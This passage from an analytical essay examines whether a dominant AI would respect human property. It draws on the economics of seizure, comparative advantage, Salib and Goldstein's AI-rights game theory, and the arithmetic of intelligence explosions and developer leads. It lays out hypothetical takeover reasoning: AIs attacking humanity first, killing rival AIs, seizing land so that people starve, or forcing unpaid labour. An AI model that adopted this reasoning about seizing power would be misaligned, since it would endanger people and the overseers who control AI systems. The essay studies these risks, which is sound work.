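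Filan's last worry was a chain reaction, in which one AI expropriates somebody and the others then have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of starting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another. Nobody could police a singleton, although it could police other AIs very well.

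### When seizing pays

Suppose some assets yield 100 a year to their owners, and a ruler taxes the yield at 30 per cent. The ruler could seize the assets and run them itself, producing k times as much as the owners do. Seizing them has a one-off cost C, for soldiers, damage and disruption. It also causes a loss D, because other agents lose confidence in the ruler and invest less, leave or retaliate. If the ruler discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, it gains by seizing when

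(k − 0.3) × 100 / 0.05 > C + D.

If k is 0.2, the ruler collects 20 a year instead of 30, so it never gains, even if seizing is free. If k is 1, it gains whenever C and D total less than 1,400.

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) uses the low-k case to explain why bandits become kings. It describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. A "stationary bandit" like Feng takes only part of what people produce, because they will produce more if they can keep the rest. Assadi tells a similar story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxes would be worth more. The Mongols could easily have seized the farms, but they held back because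 they couldn't have farmed them nearly as well.

AI threatens this protection by raising k, so the doubts about planning in the previous section also matter here. If a singleton still needed people's knowledge to run their businesses, k would be low for those businesses, and the singleton would do better to tax them than to seize them. k might be close to 1 for a copper mine long before it was for a restaurant, in which case mine owners would be in danger first.

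Olson also thought that subjects had reason to wish their king a long life. A king who expects to fall within a year gets only 30 more in tax from these assets, so he gains by stripping them if he can sell the parts for 200. A king who expects to reign for decades and leave the throne to his son would rather protect them. But his patience helps owners only because they run the assets better than he could. If k is 1, patience makes seizing more attractive, and the gain rises from 1,400 to 7,000 at a discount rate of 1 per cent. D would also rise if the loss of confidence lasted, but an immortal and highly productive ruler would not necessarily protect owners better than Olson's long-lived king.

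A singleton has no rival powers, so D depends only on how its own subjects and, if it has any, its officials react. Suppose other owners have assets yielding 900 a year and respond to a seizure by producing a third less. The ruler loses 90 a year in tax, worth 1,800 in total, which is enough to deter that seizure even if k is 1. But a strike deters only a ruler that can't replace the strikers, and a ruler with a k of 1 could seize their assets as well and collect 1,000 a year from the whole economy instead of 300.

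Filan made much the same point about AIs. If the strongest AIs did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did the rest, the strongest might kill the others and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their own computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be better suited to simple work. Destroying the computers would raise C, and a lasting advantage for small models would keep k low. Both are possible, but neither depends on the strongest AIs respecting property.

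Edward I of England and Philip IV of France generally had reason to treat their lenders well, but that reason weakened when they found replacements. Edward confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a large enough scale to lend to him instead. Philip did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

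Because seizure can be very wasteful, the owners might pay the ruler to leave them alone. If k is 0.6 and we ignore C and D, the ruler gains 600 by seizing assets that are worth 1,400 to their owners after tax. If the owners paid the ruler 1,000 not to seize the assets, both sides would be 400 better off than under seizure. But once the ruler has the money, it could gain another 600 by seizing the assets anyway. This is the commitment problem, and owners who foresee it won't pay.

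They could pay in instalments instead. If they agreed to a tax of 61 a year, the ruler would lose by seizing the assets, because it could make only 60 from them itself. That deal doesn't depend on trust, though taxes that high might discourage production. The owners' terms also get worse as the ruler becomes more capable. If k were 0.95, they would have to hand over more than 95 of every 100 they produced, and if k were 1, even handing over everything would not make seizure a loss for the ruler.

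A ruler could try to earn trust by behaving well for many years. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that this has very rarely worked, because sooner or later a ruler needs money badly, often for a war, and stops caring about future loans. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan, and they received nothing more until 1628.

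Constraints on the Crown worked better. After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of a loan or dismiss judges on its own. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now believed the government's promises. The king benefited too, because he could afford a major war against France.

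Historians dispute how much changed in 1688. Cox (2012) agrees with North and Weingast on access to credit, but also cites scholars who found no sharp break in many other measures. Dividing power may not be enough to make a government more trustworthy. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto does so only if partisan interests in the society are aligned in certain ways.

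The threat of being dethroned held the king to the settlement, and it was credible because Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings. North and Weingast also doubt that the original revolt against Charles I would have succeeded if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. Olson traces the settlement to a stalemate in which no faction could overpower the rest, so each wanted independent courts as insurance against the others. He argues that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promise, because by definition no judge can overrule an autocrat. For the same reason, nobody could enforce the promises of a singleton that acts as one body.

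A singleton has no rivals to fight, so it would not have the sudden need for money that drove many kings to break their word. But it would also have less reason to want people's trust. William III accepted limits on his power partly because he needed taxes and loans, and a singleton that could produce everything itself would need neither.

### What could still restrain it

The singleton's own values might protect owners. Suppose it cares about each unit of income in their hands w times as much as about a unit in its own. Ignoring C and D again, it gains by seizing when

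(k − 0.3) × 100 > 70w.

If k is 0.6, a w of about 0.43 is enough to protect the owners. If k is 1, they are protected only if the singleton cares about their income as much as its own. Mild goodwill therefore protects people less as the singleton becomes more productive. This is too pessimistic if a singleton that controls a galaxy would gain little from taking a few farms. But values can also make a ruler more dangerous than its material interests would. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples.

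A singleton devoted to human welfare might not protect markets either. It might cancel the sale of a mine because it thought the buyer would be better off without the mine. It would let market results it disliked stand only if it valued respecting property rights as well as the people those rights protect.

The singleton might instead bind itself in a way that others could verify. Some people imagine AIs showing one another their source code to prove that they will keep a promise. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so reading the code might prove little. He is more intrigued by "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement would build together to enforce it. However, one party might hide a back door that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find, and humans would be the less sophisticated party in a treaty with a superintelligence. A treaty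 bot would also have to be strong enough to stop the singleton, which would mean the singleton was no longer supreme. An agent could accept such a limit, as William III did, but it would have the best reason to do so while it still needed allies.

Finally, a singleton might doubt that it is supreme. It might suspect that a distant civilisation will arrive one day, or that somebody is running it in a simulation to see how it behaves. Even small doubts could matter if it had enough to lose. If a stronger power would punish theft by taking everything the singleton had, worth 1,000,000 in the model's units, a 0.14 per cent chance of this would cancel out a gain of 1,400 from theft.

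Filan takes seriously the related possibility that agents too far apart to communicate might still cooperate by working out what the others would do. Assadi accepts this where one agent knows enough about another to simulate it, but not where it knows nothing about the other, because one can imagine an unknown being with any preferences. His objection also applies to the fear of a hidden judge, since the singleton would be deterred only if it thought a power that punishes theft was more likely than one that rewards it.

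## Would a far stronger agent still gain from trade?

A powerful agent might leave other owners alone because it fears punishment or because it does better by trading with them. Even a superintelligence that could do every job better than humans might still have a use for human workers, because it would have to choose what to spend its resources on.

### One repair for five designs

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or do 100 repairs in an hour, and a human can make 1 design or do 1 repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the human gives up only 1. She therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning that she gives up less of other goods to do each one, even though she is a hundred times slower at them.

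If they trade 5 designs for each repair, the human gets 5 designs instead of 1 for an hour's work, and the AI gives up 5 designs instead of 10 for a repair. Any rate between 1 and 10 designs per repair would leave both better off.

The human doesn't necessarily become less useful as the AI improves. If the AI became ten times faster at designing only, it would give up 100 designs to make one repair, so it would offer her much more for each of hers. If it became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 10 designs per repair, and nothing would change. But if it became ten times faster at repairs only, it would give up just 1 design per repair, the same as she does, and they would have no reason to trade. Her prospects therefore depend on the AI's relative speed at the two tasks rather than its overall speed.

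The example so far leaves out the land and energy needed to keep her alive. Suppose the AI could produce 15 designs with the land and energy that sustain her for that hour. Trading with her at a price of 5 designs saves the AI 5 designs, so it gains more by taking the land and energy and doing its own repairs. Even if she worked for barely more than 1 design, the trade would save the AI less than 9.

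The AI might not need force to get her land. If she rents it, the AI can offer the landlord almost 15 designs, while nobody will pay her more than 10 for her hour of work. She would be lawfully outbid and lose her home. If she owned plenty of land, she could live on part of it and let the rest to the AI at a high rent, but only as long as the AI respected her title. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain by trading what they already have, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage or make trade more profitable than seizing the other side's property.

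### Turning one battle into many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base a theory of peace on gains from trade. They treat all AIs as a single player, so their argument could apply to an agent with no peers to fear, a case in which Assadi's argument about property fails.

The model assumes that companies own their AIs and may switch off or retrain any whose goals differ from the company's. An AI that expects this has a reason to disable humanity first, and people who expect such an attack have a reason to act sooner. The model gives each side two options.

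| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

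A treaty wouldn't help, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a law against deleting AIs would be enough. It would make AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to repeal it.

They propose instead that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each side gets 3 from an honest trade but only 2 if one of them cheats and the dispute goes to court. Both therefore honor the deal, and they can trade again the next day. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

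Peace still isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs these rights early, while people could still exploit them safely, because doing so would be better evidence of good intentions than a promise made under threat.

The model ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 per cent. That limit is equivalent to a discount rate of about 20 per cent a year if trades are daily, but only about 3 per cent if they are weekly. The payoffs are only illustrative, so these rates are not predictions.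 But a sufficiently impatient AI would attack even if it could trade forever.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the winner's 5,000 never grows. An AI that defeated humanity could put what it seized to work. If it could also produce 3 a day without human help, it would have the 5,000 as well as everything trade would have brought. The result therefore depends on people doing something the AI can't cheaply replace. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that if human labour became worthless to AIs, the AIs' best strategy would again be to seize what humans have.

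They also limit the argument to AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating humanity but would run a real risk in trying. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already far stronger than that, they write, "We are dead either way." They think the moderate range is very wide, because even a superintelligence might lose valuable resources in a war, especially if people destroyed those resources while losing.

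When war would destroy resources, both sides can gain from a peaceful bargain, but the weaker side's share may be tiny. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would expect to end up with 40 per cent, so both would prefer any split that gave them more than that. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it would expect to end up with about 98 per cent. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, so a rational AI might keep the peace, but any such deal would leave humanity with less than 2 per cent.

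Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence about human groups, but neither side in these cases could have replaced the other's workers with copies of its own.

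### How long would people be worth hiring?

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays Betty $300 to do it. Alice hires Betty because her time is limited. An AI could copy itself, so it would more likely be short of the chips or energy to run the copies than of time.

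Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants above all to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it can hire people to maintain its servers and use every chip to look for primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so it can pay them in energy or medicines that it can easily spare. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and then be short only of chips.

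That might protect people for some time, but probably not indefinitely. Chip factories use land, energy and materials, so an AI that could build more factories would again want resources that people need to live. People might also sell resources to an AI that could use them better, but this would give the AI a reason to keep the peace only until it had bought what it wanted.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 podcast interview, Filan objected that wages could fall below what people need to survive. Salib agreed. He said that if far more people could do the available jobs than AIs needed, they would bid wages down to almost nothing "and everybody dies".

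Filan also asked what would happen if both sides could see that trade would eventually stop being worthwhile. Suppose everyone knows that in ten years AIs will no longer need people. People would expect an attack then and would want to strike just before it. The AIs would want to strike before that, and the same reasoning repeats until it leads to war today. Salib agreed that a predictable end in the near future would probably have this effect, though he thought an end two million years away might not matter.

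Filan suggested, half-jokingly, that if peace depends on nobody knowing when people will stop being useful, perhaps nobody should investigate, or at least nobody should tell the AIs. Salib granted that both sides have to believe trade could go on indefinitely, but he still thought more knowledge would probably help people shape the future. Relying on this kind of ignorance seems unwise, since a superintelligence would probably be better than anyone at forecasting its own needs.

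Trade could also make war more tempting. Filan imagined sending an AI chips in return for treating a mole on his back, and the AI using them to get better at fighting before it treated the mole. Salib said that people should be "medium worried" about this. He pointed out that the United States faces no serious military barrier to seizing Guatemala's natural resources, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee. The example is good evidence that the strong often trade with weaker people whose work they need. But an American conqueror would still need people to grow the coffee, so the example is poor evidence about an AI that could run the plantations with robots.

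### Why nobody hires ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), whose argument Assadi borrowed, thinks they misunderstand the ant example. Besides cleaning pipes, ants could chase off other insects or mend cracks in places people can't reach. She roughly estimates that a million ants eat about $3 of sugar a day and could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for $5. Light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

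She argues that we don't trade with ants because they can't understand an offer and may not remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. She adds that killing ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs, because most of what they could offer is work they haven't yet done.

This is a good reply to the claim that weakness alone makes a creature useless. But the ants in her examples would be valuable mainly because they can do things people can't, and she concedes that humans may eventually have no such advantage over AIs. Being able to communicate isn't enough either. Horses followed instructions well enough to pull ploughs and carts, but farmers and hauliers stopped using them once engines did the work more cheaply.

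Filan thought that communication itself might become too much work. A server room might be so finely tuned that a cleaner could touch some parts only with one kind of broom and other parts not at all, and explaining this might take more effort than sweeping the floor. In the example with repairs and designs, hiring the human saves the AI 5 designs, or 18 seconds of work. If explaining the job and checking the result take longer than that, the AI is better off doing the repair itself.

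Grace doubts that the gap in understanding would matter so much, because a useful bargain can be very simple. People would gain if they could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey. An AI could also use a small model to talk to people, much as a company has a supervisor brief the cleaners rather than its chief engineer. That would reduce the effort of explaining a job, but the small model might also be able to control a robot that did the job instead of a person.

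### Customers who never buy anything back

Buyers may also have a reason to avoid a more capable seller. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that pass a fixed stock of money among themselves and care about their long-run average benefit. An agent keeps any money it spends on its own production. If it buys from another agent, the money comes back only if that agent buys something in return.

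Suppose A gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar it spends on itself and *b* from each dollar it spends with B, and B spends all its money with A. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of *a* per dollar. If A spends everything with B, it holds only half the money on average, so its benefit is *b*/2 per dollar of the total. A therefore gains by buying from B only if *b* is more than twice *a*. Not trading is always an equilibrium in the two-agent model, because an agent that starts buying when the other doesn't loses its money and gets no customers.

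With more agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which the most powerful ones contribute nothing to the rest. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two humans and an AI. The first human gets a benefit of 100 for each unit of money she spends with the AI but only 5 for each unit she spends with the second human. She still buys from the second human, who buys from her in return. The AI buys only from itself, so any money she spent with it would never come back to her.

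The result depends heavily on the fixed stock of money. If a real AI sold people its products and never spent what it earned, people could issue more money and would in effect have got the products for nothing. The result also requires the first human to be very patient. If she discounted the future by more than about 2.5 per cent a round, she would take the AI's 100 at once.

The models make it easier to imagine people and AIs having separate economies. An AI that wanted nothing from people would not have to end the markets among them. But neither model includes land that both sides need or allows theft, so we can't use them to predict whether people would keep enough to continue trading with one another.

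### What force can't take

The sixth premise in the case for obsolescence is that the dominant agent would gain less by trading with other owners than by taking what they have. This is most plausible for things like land, energy and finished machines, which a strong enough agent could seize with little effort and use at least as well as their owners do. Work is different because it doesn't exist until somebody does it, and killing the worker prevents any more of it.

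But an agent that can use force has options besides trade. Suppose the land and energy that keep the human repairer alive for an hour would yield the AI only 3 designs instead of 15. The AI gains 3 designs by taking the land and energy and letting her starve, 5 by trading with her at the old price, and 10 by seizing the land and letting her stay in return for one unpaid repair an hour. It therefore gains most by keeping her alive to do repairs without paying her.

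Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that AIs need the right to sue because, if people could destroy them with impunity, any contract people offered would be more like a threat. People would be in the same position dealing with an AI that no court could restrain. Grace's bargain with the ants could also be either a trade or a threat. Ants that leave the house in exchange for honey are better off than if nobody had spoken to them, whereas ants that leave to avoid slaughter are better off only than if they had been killed.

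Forced workers may need guarding, and they may hide what they know or do the job badly. If this wasted more than 5 of the 10 designs, the AI would do better to pay the workers. So gains from trade are most likely to survive a great difference in power when they depend on willing effort or on knowledge people can conceal. A superintelligence might be very good at supervision, though, which would shrink even these gains.

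The gains from trade would last longer if the AI valued people's willingness in itself. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer, for its own sake, that people do certain tasks. If an AI wanted to hear people sing because they felt like it, it could not get this by threatening them, however strong it became. It would have a lasting reason to leave those people free, but not necessarily to let them own property such as a mine.

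## Can competition among AI developers end in one dominant agent?

The first premise in the case for obsolescence is that one agent will come to dominate by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Several companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and the leader is usually only weeks or months ahead. Even a lead this short might matter a great deal in AI, unlike in most industries, because if progress became very fast, the leader would go through the fast period first.

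### How a lag becomes a gap

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a front-runner's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead it is, how quickly its ideas spread to rivals, and how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The first project will probably finish before the second begins if takeoff lasts days or weeks, but many projects will probably go through it together if it lasts decades. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if takeoff lasted months or a few years. To form a singleton, the front-runner must also be willing to use its advantage, and the United States was unwilling to use its nuclear monopoly that way in the late 1940s.

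The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, T months later, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(T/d).

A four-month lag leaves the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If capability doubles every week, the same lag covers about 17 doublings, which leaves the leader about 130,000 times as capable.

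The largest figure requires weekly doublings to continue for the whole four months. Suppose instead that the leader runs out of easy improvements after five weeks, and its progress returns to one doubling every four months. It would then be about 52 times as capable as its rival, and would stay that far ahead for 12 weeks, until the rival began its own five-week spurt. After that spurt, the leader would again be only twice as capable as the rival. Whether it could dominate the world would depend on what it could do in those 12 weeks. It might have time to sabotage its rival's computers, but probably not to build many factories.

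The lag can also change. A rival that steals the leader's model catches up immediately. A rival that can only buy access to the model can still train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it earns no revenue from selling access. Competition for customers therefore helps ideas spread, and a leader that no longer needed customers would be harder to catch up with.

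### When AIs do the research

The usual explanation of how progress could become so fast is that AIs would take over AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model this with a parameter r. Assadi explains r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

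Suppose AIs do all the research, and twice the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much new research as the one before, but the AIs also work twice as fast, so it takes the same time. More generally, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three take:

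| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below. With r at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 14 months, so something would have to stop the process before then.

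This also shows how a lead could grow without the lag getting any longer. If r is 2, the leader completes eight doublings in just under 13 months, and each doubling then takes about a week. A rival four months behind has completed only three, so the leader has gone from 2 times ahead to 32 times ahead. If r is only 1.2, doublings don't become weekly until software is about 30 million times as efficient as it was at the start, and efficiency may reach a limit long before that.

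Researchers estimate r by comparing past improvements in a technology with the effort that went into them. Assadi considers the estimates extremely noisy. He most trusts the one for computer chess, which is also the lowest, because there is a continuous record of changes to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Other estimates use measures of research effort such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. In fields with reliable records, such as soybean yields, r is typically below 1, although estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research.

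Yet Assadi puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent. Recent progress has relied on more chips and more data, and an explosion would be over too quickly for anyone to add many chips. AIs would also have to generate all their own data, which he thinks would be expensive in some fields and impossible in others. For example, an AI can discover new facts about chess without observing the world, but not new facts about geography. If r had an even chance of exceeding 1 before accounting for these two constraints, he must think they would prevent an explosion in 80 to 90 per cent of the cases where it did.

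Some evidence suggests that the supply of chips constrains AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If most ideas need testing on scarce chips, a million extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting. But better researchers might choose better experiments, and an attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

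The data constraint is more doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Another group argues that better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they have. Cunningham and colleagues add that AIs could help design the simulated tasks on which new models practise.

Assadi's estimate is defensible, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration. They recommend targeted experiments instead of more estimates from weak historical data. Even the proponents Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and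 say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

### One project or the whole economy

Even a very fast takeoff wouldn't leave one agent in charge if everyone went through it together. Whether one project would pull far ahead was one of the main disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which a single AI project improved its own software until it was far ahead of everyone else. He pointed out that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same design, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. A few insights into how to think might therefore make an AI vastly more capable, and an AI that found one could use it to look for the next.

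Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up. After farming began, and again after the Industrial Revolution, world output began to double much more often, but no single village or firm took over the world. He thought that intelligence consisted mostly of many small pieces of knowledge and technique, and that no team could produce them all, so each would do better by buying and borrowing from others. Yudkowsky replied that parts of one AI might be useless in another with a different design, and that a team with an important insight might keep it secret.

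Each of them was partly right about what followed. Leading models need chips, electricity and data from a worldwide network of suppliers, and nobody has built one with a handful of people and a few computers. That fits Hanson's picture better. But developers train these models on huge collections of text instead of entering facts by hand, and much the same design works for poetry and programming, which suggests that general insights count for a lot. Companies also share less than they did. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of an annual AI report, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

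The answer may depend on which part of the industry speeds up. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. In a "full-stack" explosion, where AIs also improve chips and the factories that make them, many countries and industries would share the gains because the leader would still depend on them.

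But that would spread power only among those who took part. If a group of countries doubled their output every week, a country that joined four months late would be about 130,000 times behind them, the same gap as for the slower developer in the earlier example. An economy-wide takeoff could therefore produce a dominant alliance even if no company within it was dominant.

### Getting ahead by getting bigger

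A dominant developer might also emerge without an intelligence explosion. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that economies of scale could concentrate the AI industry, because training a leading model is very expensive while serving one more customer is cheap. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training, and each job their models do costs $1. A developer that sells 20 billion jobs breaks even at $1.50 a job, while a rival that sells 5 billion has to charge $3. The larger developer can undercut its rival, take its customers and spend the profits on a better model.

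Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. They also point out that outside investors, not customers, finance much of the developers' spending. A company with weak sales can therefore keep competing as long as investors believe in it. If investors stopped believing in these companies, several might fail or merge at about the same time.

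A merger that doubled the computing power a developer uses for training would advance it by roughly four months at the recent pace of progress. This estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

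By the same calculation, a government that pooled the chips of five equal developers would put them about nine months ahead of a sixth. The developers would also gain from sharing ideas, but might lose time reorganising. A lead of four or nine months would not be decisive at today's pace, but it would be if progress sped up enough.

Even a monopoly would have to obey the government, but a state takeover would remove that limit. Bostrom discusses how a government might notice a promising project and nationalise it. The government would already have an army, a police force and control over exports, and it could shut down or absorb the other developers in its territory. It would then need a decisive lead only over foreign states, which even a developer barely ahead of its domestic competitors could provide.

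### How far apart the developers are

The race between developers is currently close. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

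We may learn little about the companies from many of these changes. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and its predecessor GPT-5.4 Pro, had 159.4 and 157.7 points. The margin of error on each score was more than ten points wide, so it isn't certain that the newer model was better. The frequent changes are good evidence that no public model has been far ahead for long, but they don't reliably show who was ahead in a given week.

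People who compare AI models' answers find the leading developers' models close in quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings based on human votes, calculated much as chess ratings are. In March 2026, Anthropic was first with 1,503 and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Given that 22-point difference, voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 per cent of the time. They would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time over that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer rated 1,424.

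Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The four-month figure uses a lenient test that counts an open model as caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the current rate of 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months.

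Even that may be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can make the models look worse than they are.

The gap between countries is similar. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14).

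These lags can be put into the formula for a leader's advantage, and at today's pace they are modest. By the estimate used for mergers, a gap of 8 points is equivalent to about 3.4 times as much computing power for training. But Epoch collected these data while people did most of the research, so the data provide little evidence about whether rivals could keep up with a leader whose AIs did the research, especially if that leader stopped selling access to its best model.

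### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI's share of that research is growing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its Claude models. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

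Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Other developers would have to publish similar figures before anyone could use the index to compare them.

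The rising share of research work that Claude leads doesn't directly show how much faster research is getting. If the 26 per cent it leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because the people supervising it still need time.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether such help could make progress accelerate by itself, without any growth in chips or human staff. If u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, their condition is roughly

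r × u × 6.5 > 1.

The figure of 6.5 comes from the estimate that doubling software efficiency, like doubling training compute, adds about 4.5 points. The calculation uses r = 1 because software efficiency and the resources that go into research have both roughly tripled each year. To keep progress from slowing, each new point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent, so that research effort roughly doubles when efficiency doubles.

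Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what AI has done so far. When Anthropic released its coding assistant in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, and its models had improved by about 16 points. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

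That conclusion is reasonable but fragile. The 9 per cent is an average, and if the whole gain came from the last 8 points, the gain over those points would average about 19 per cent a point. The threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate puts growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. Another estimate, 2.5-fold growth, would raise it to about 18 per cent. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point, which is below all of these thresholds.

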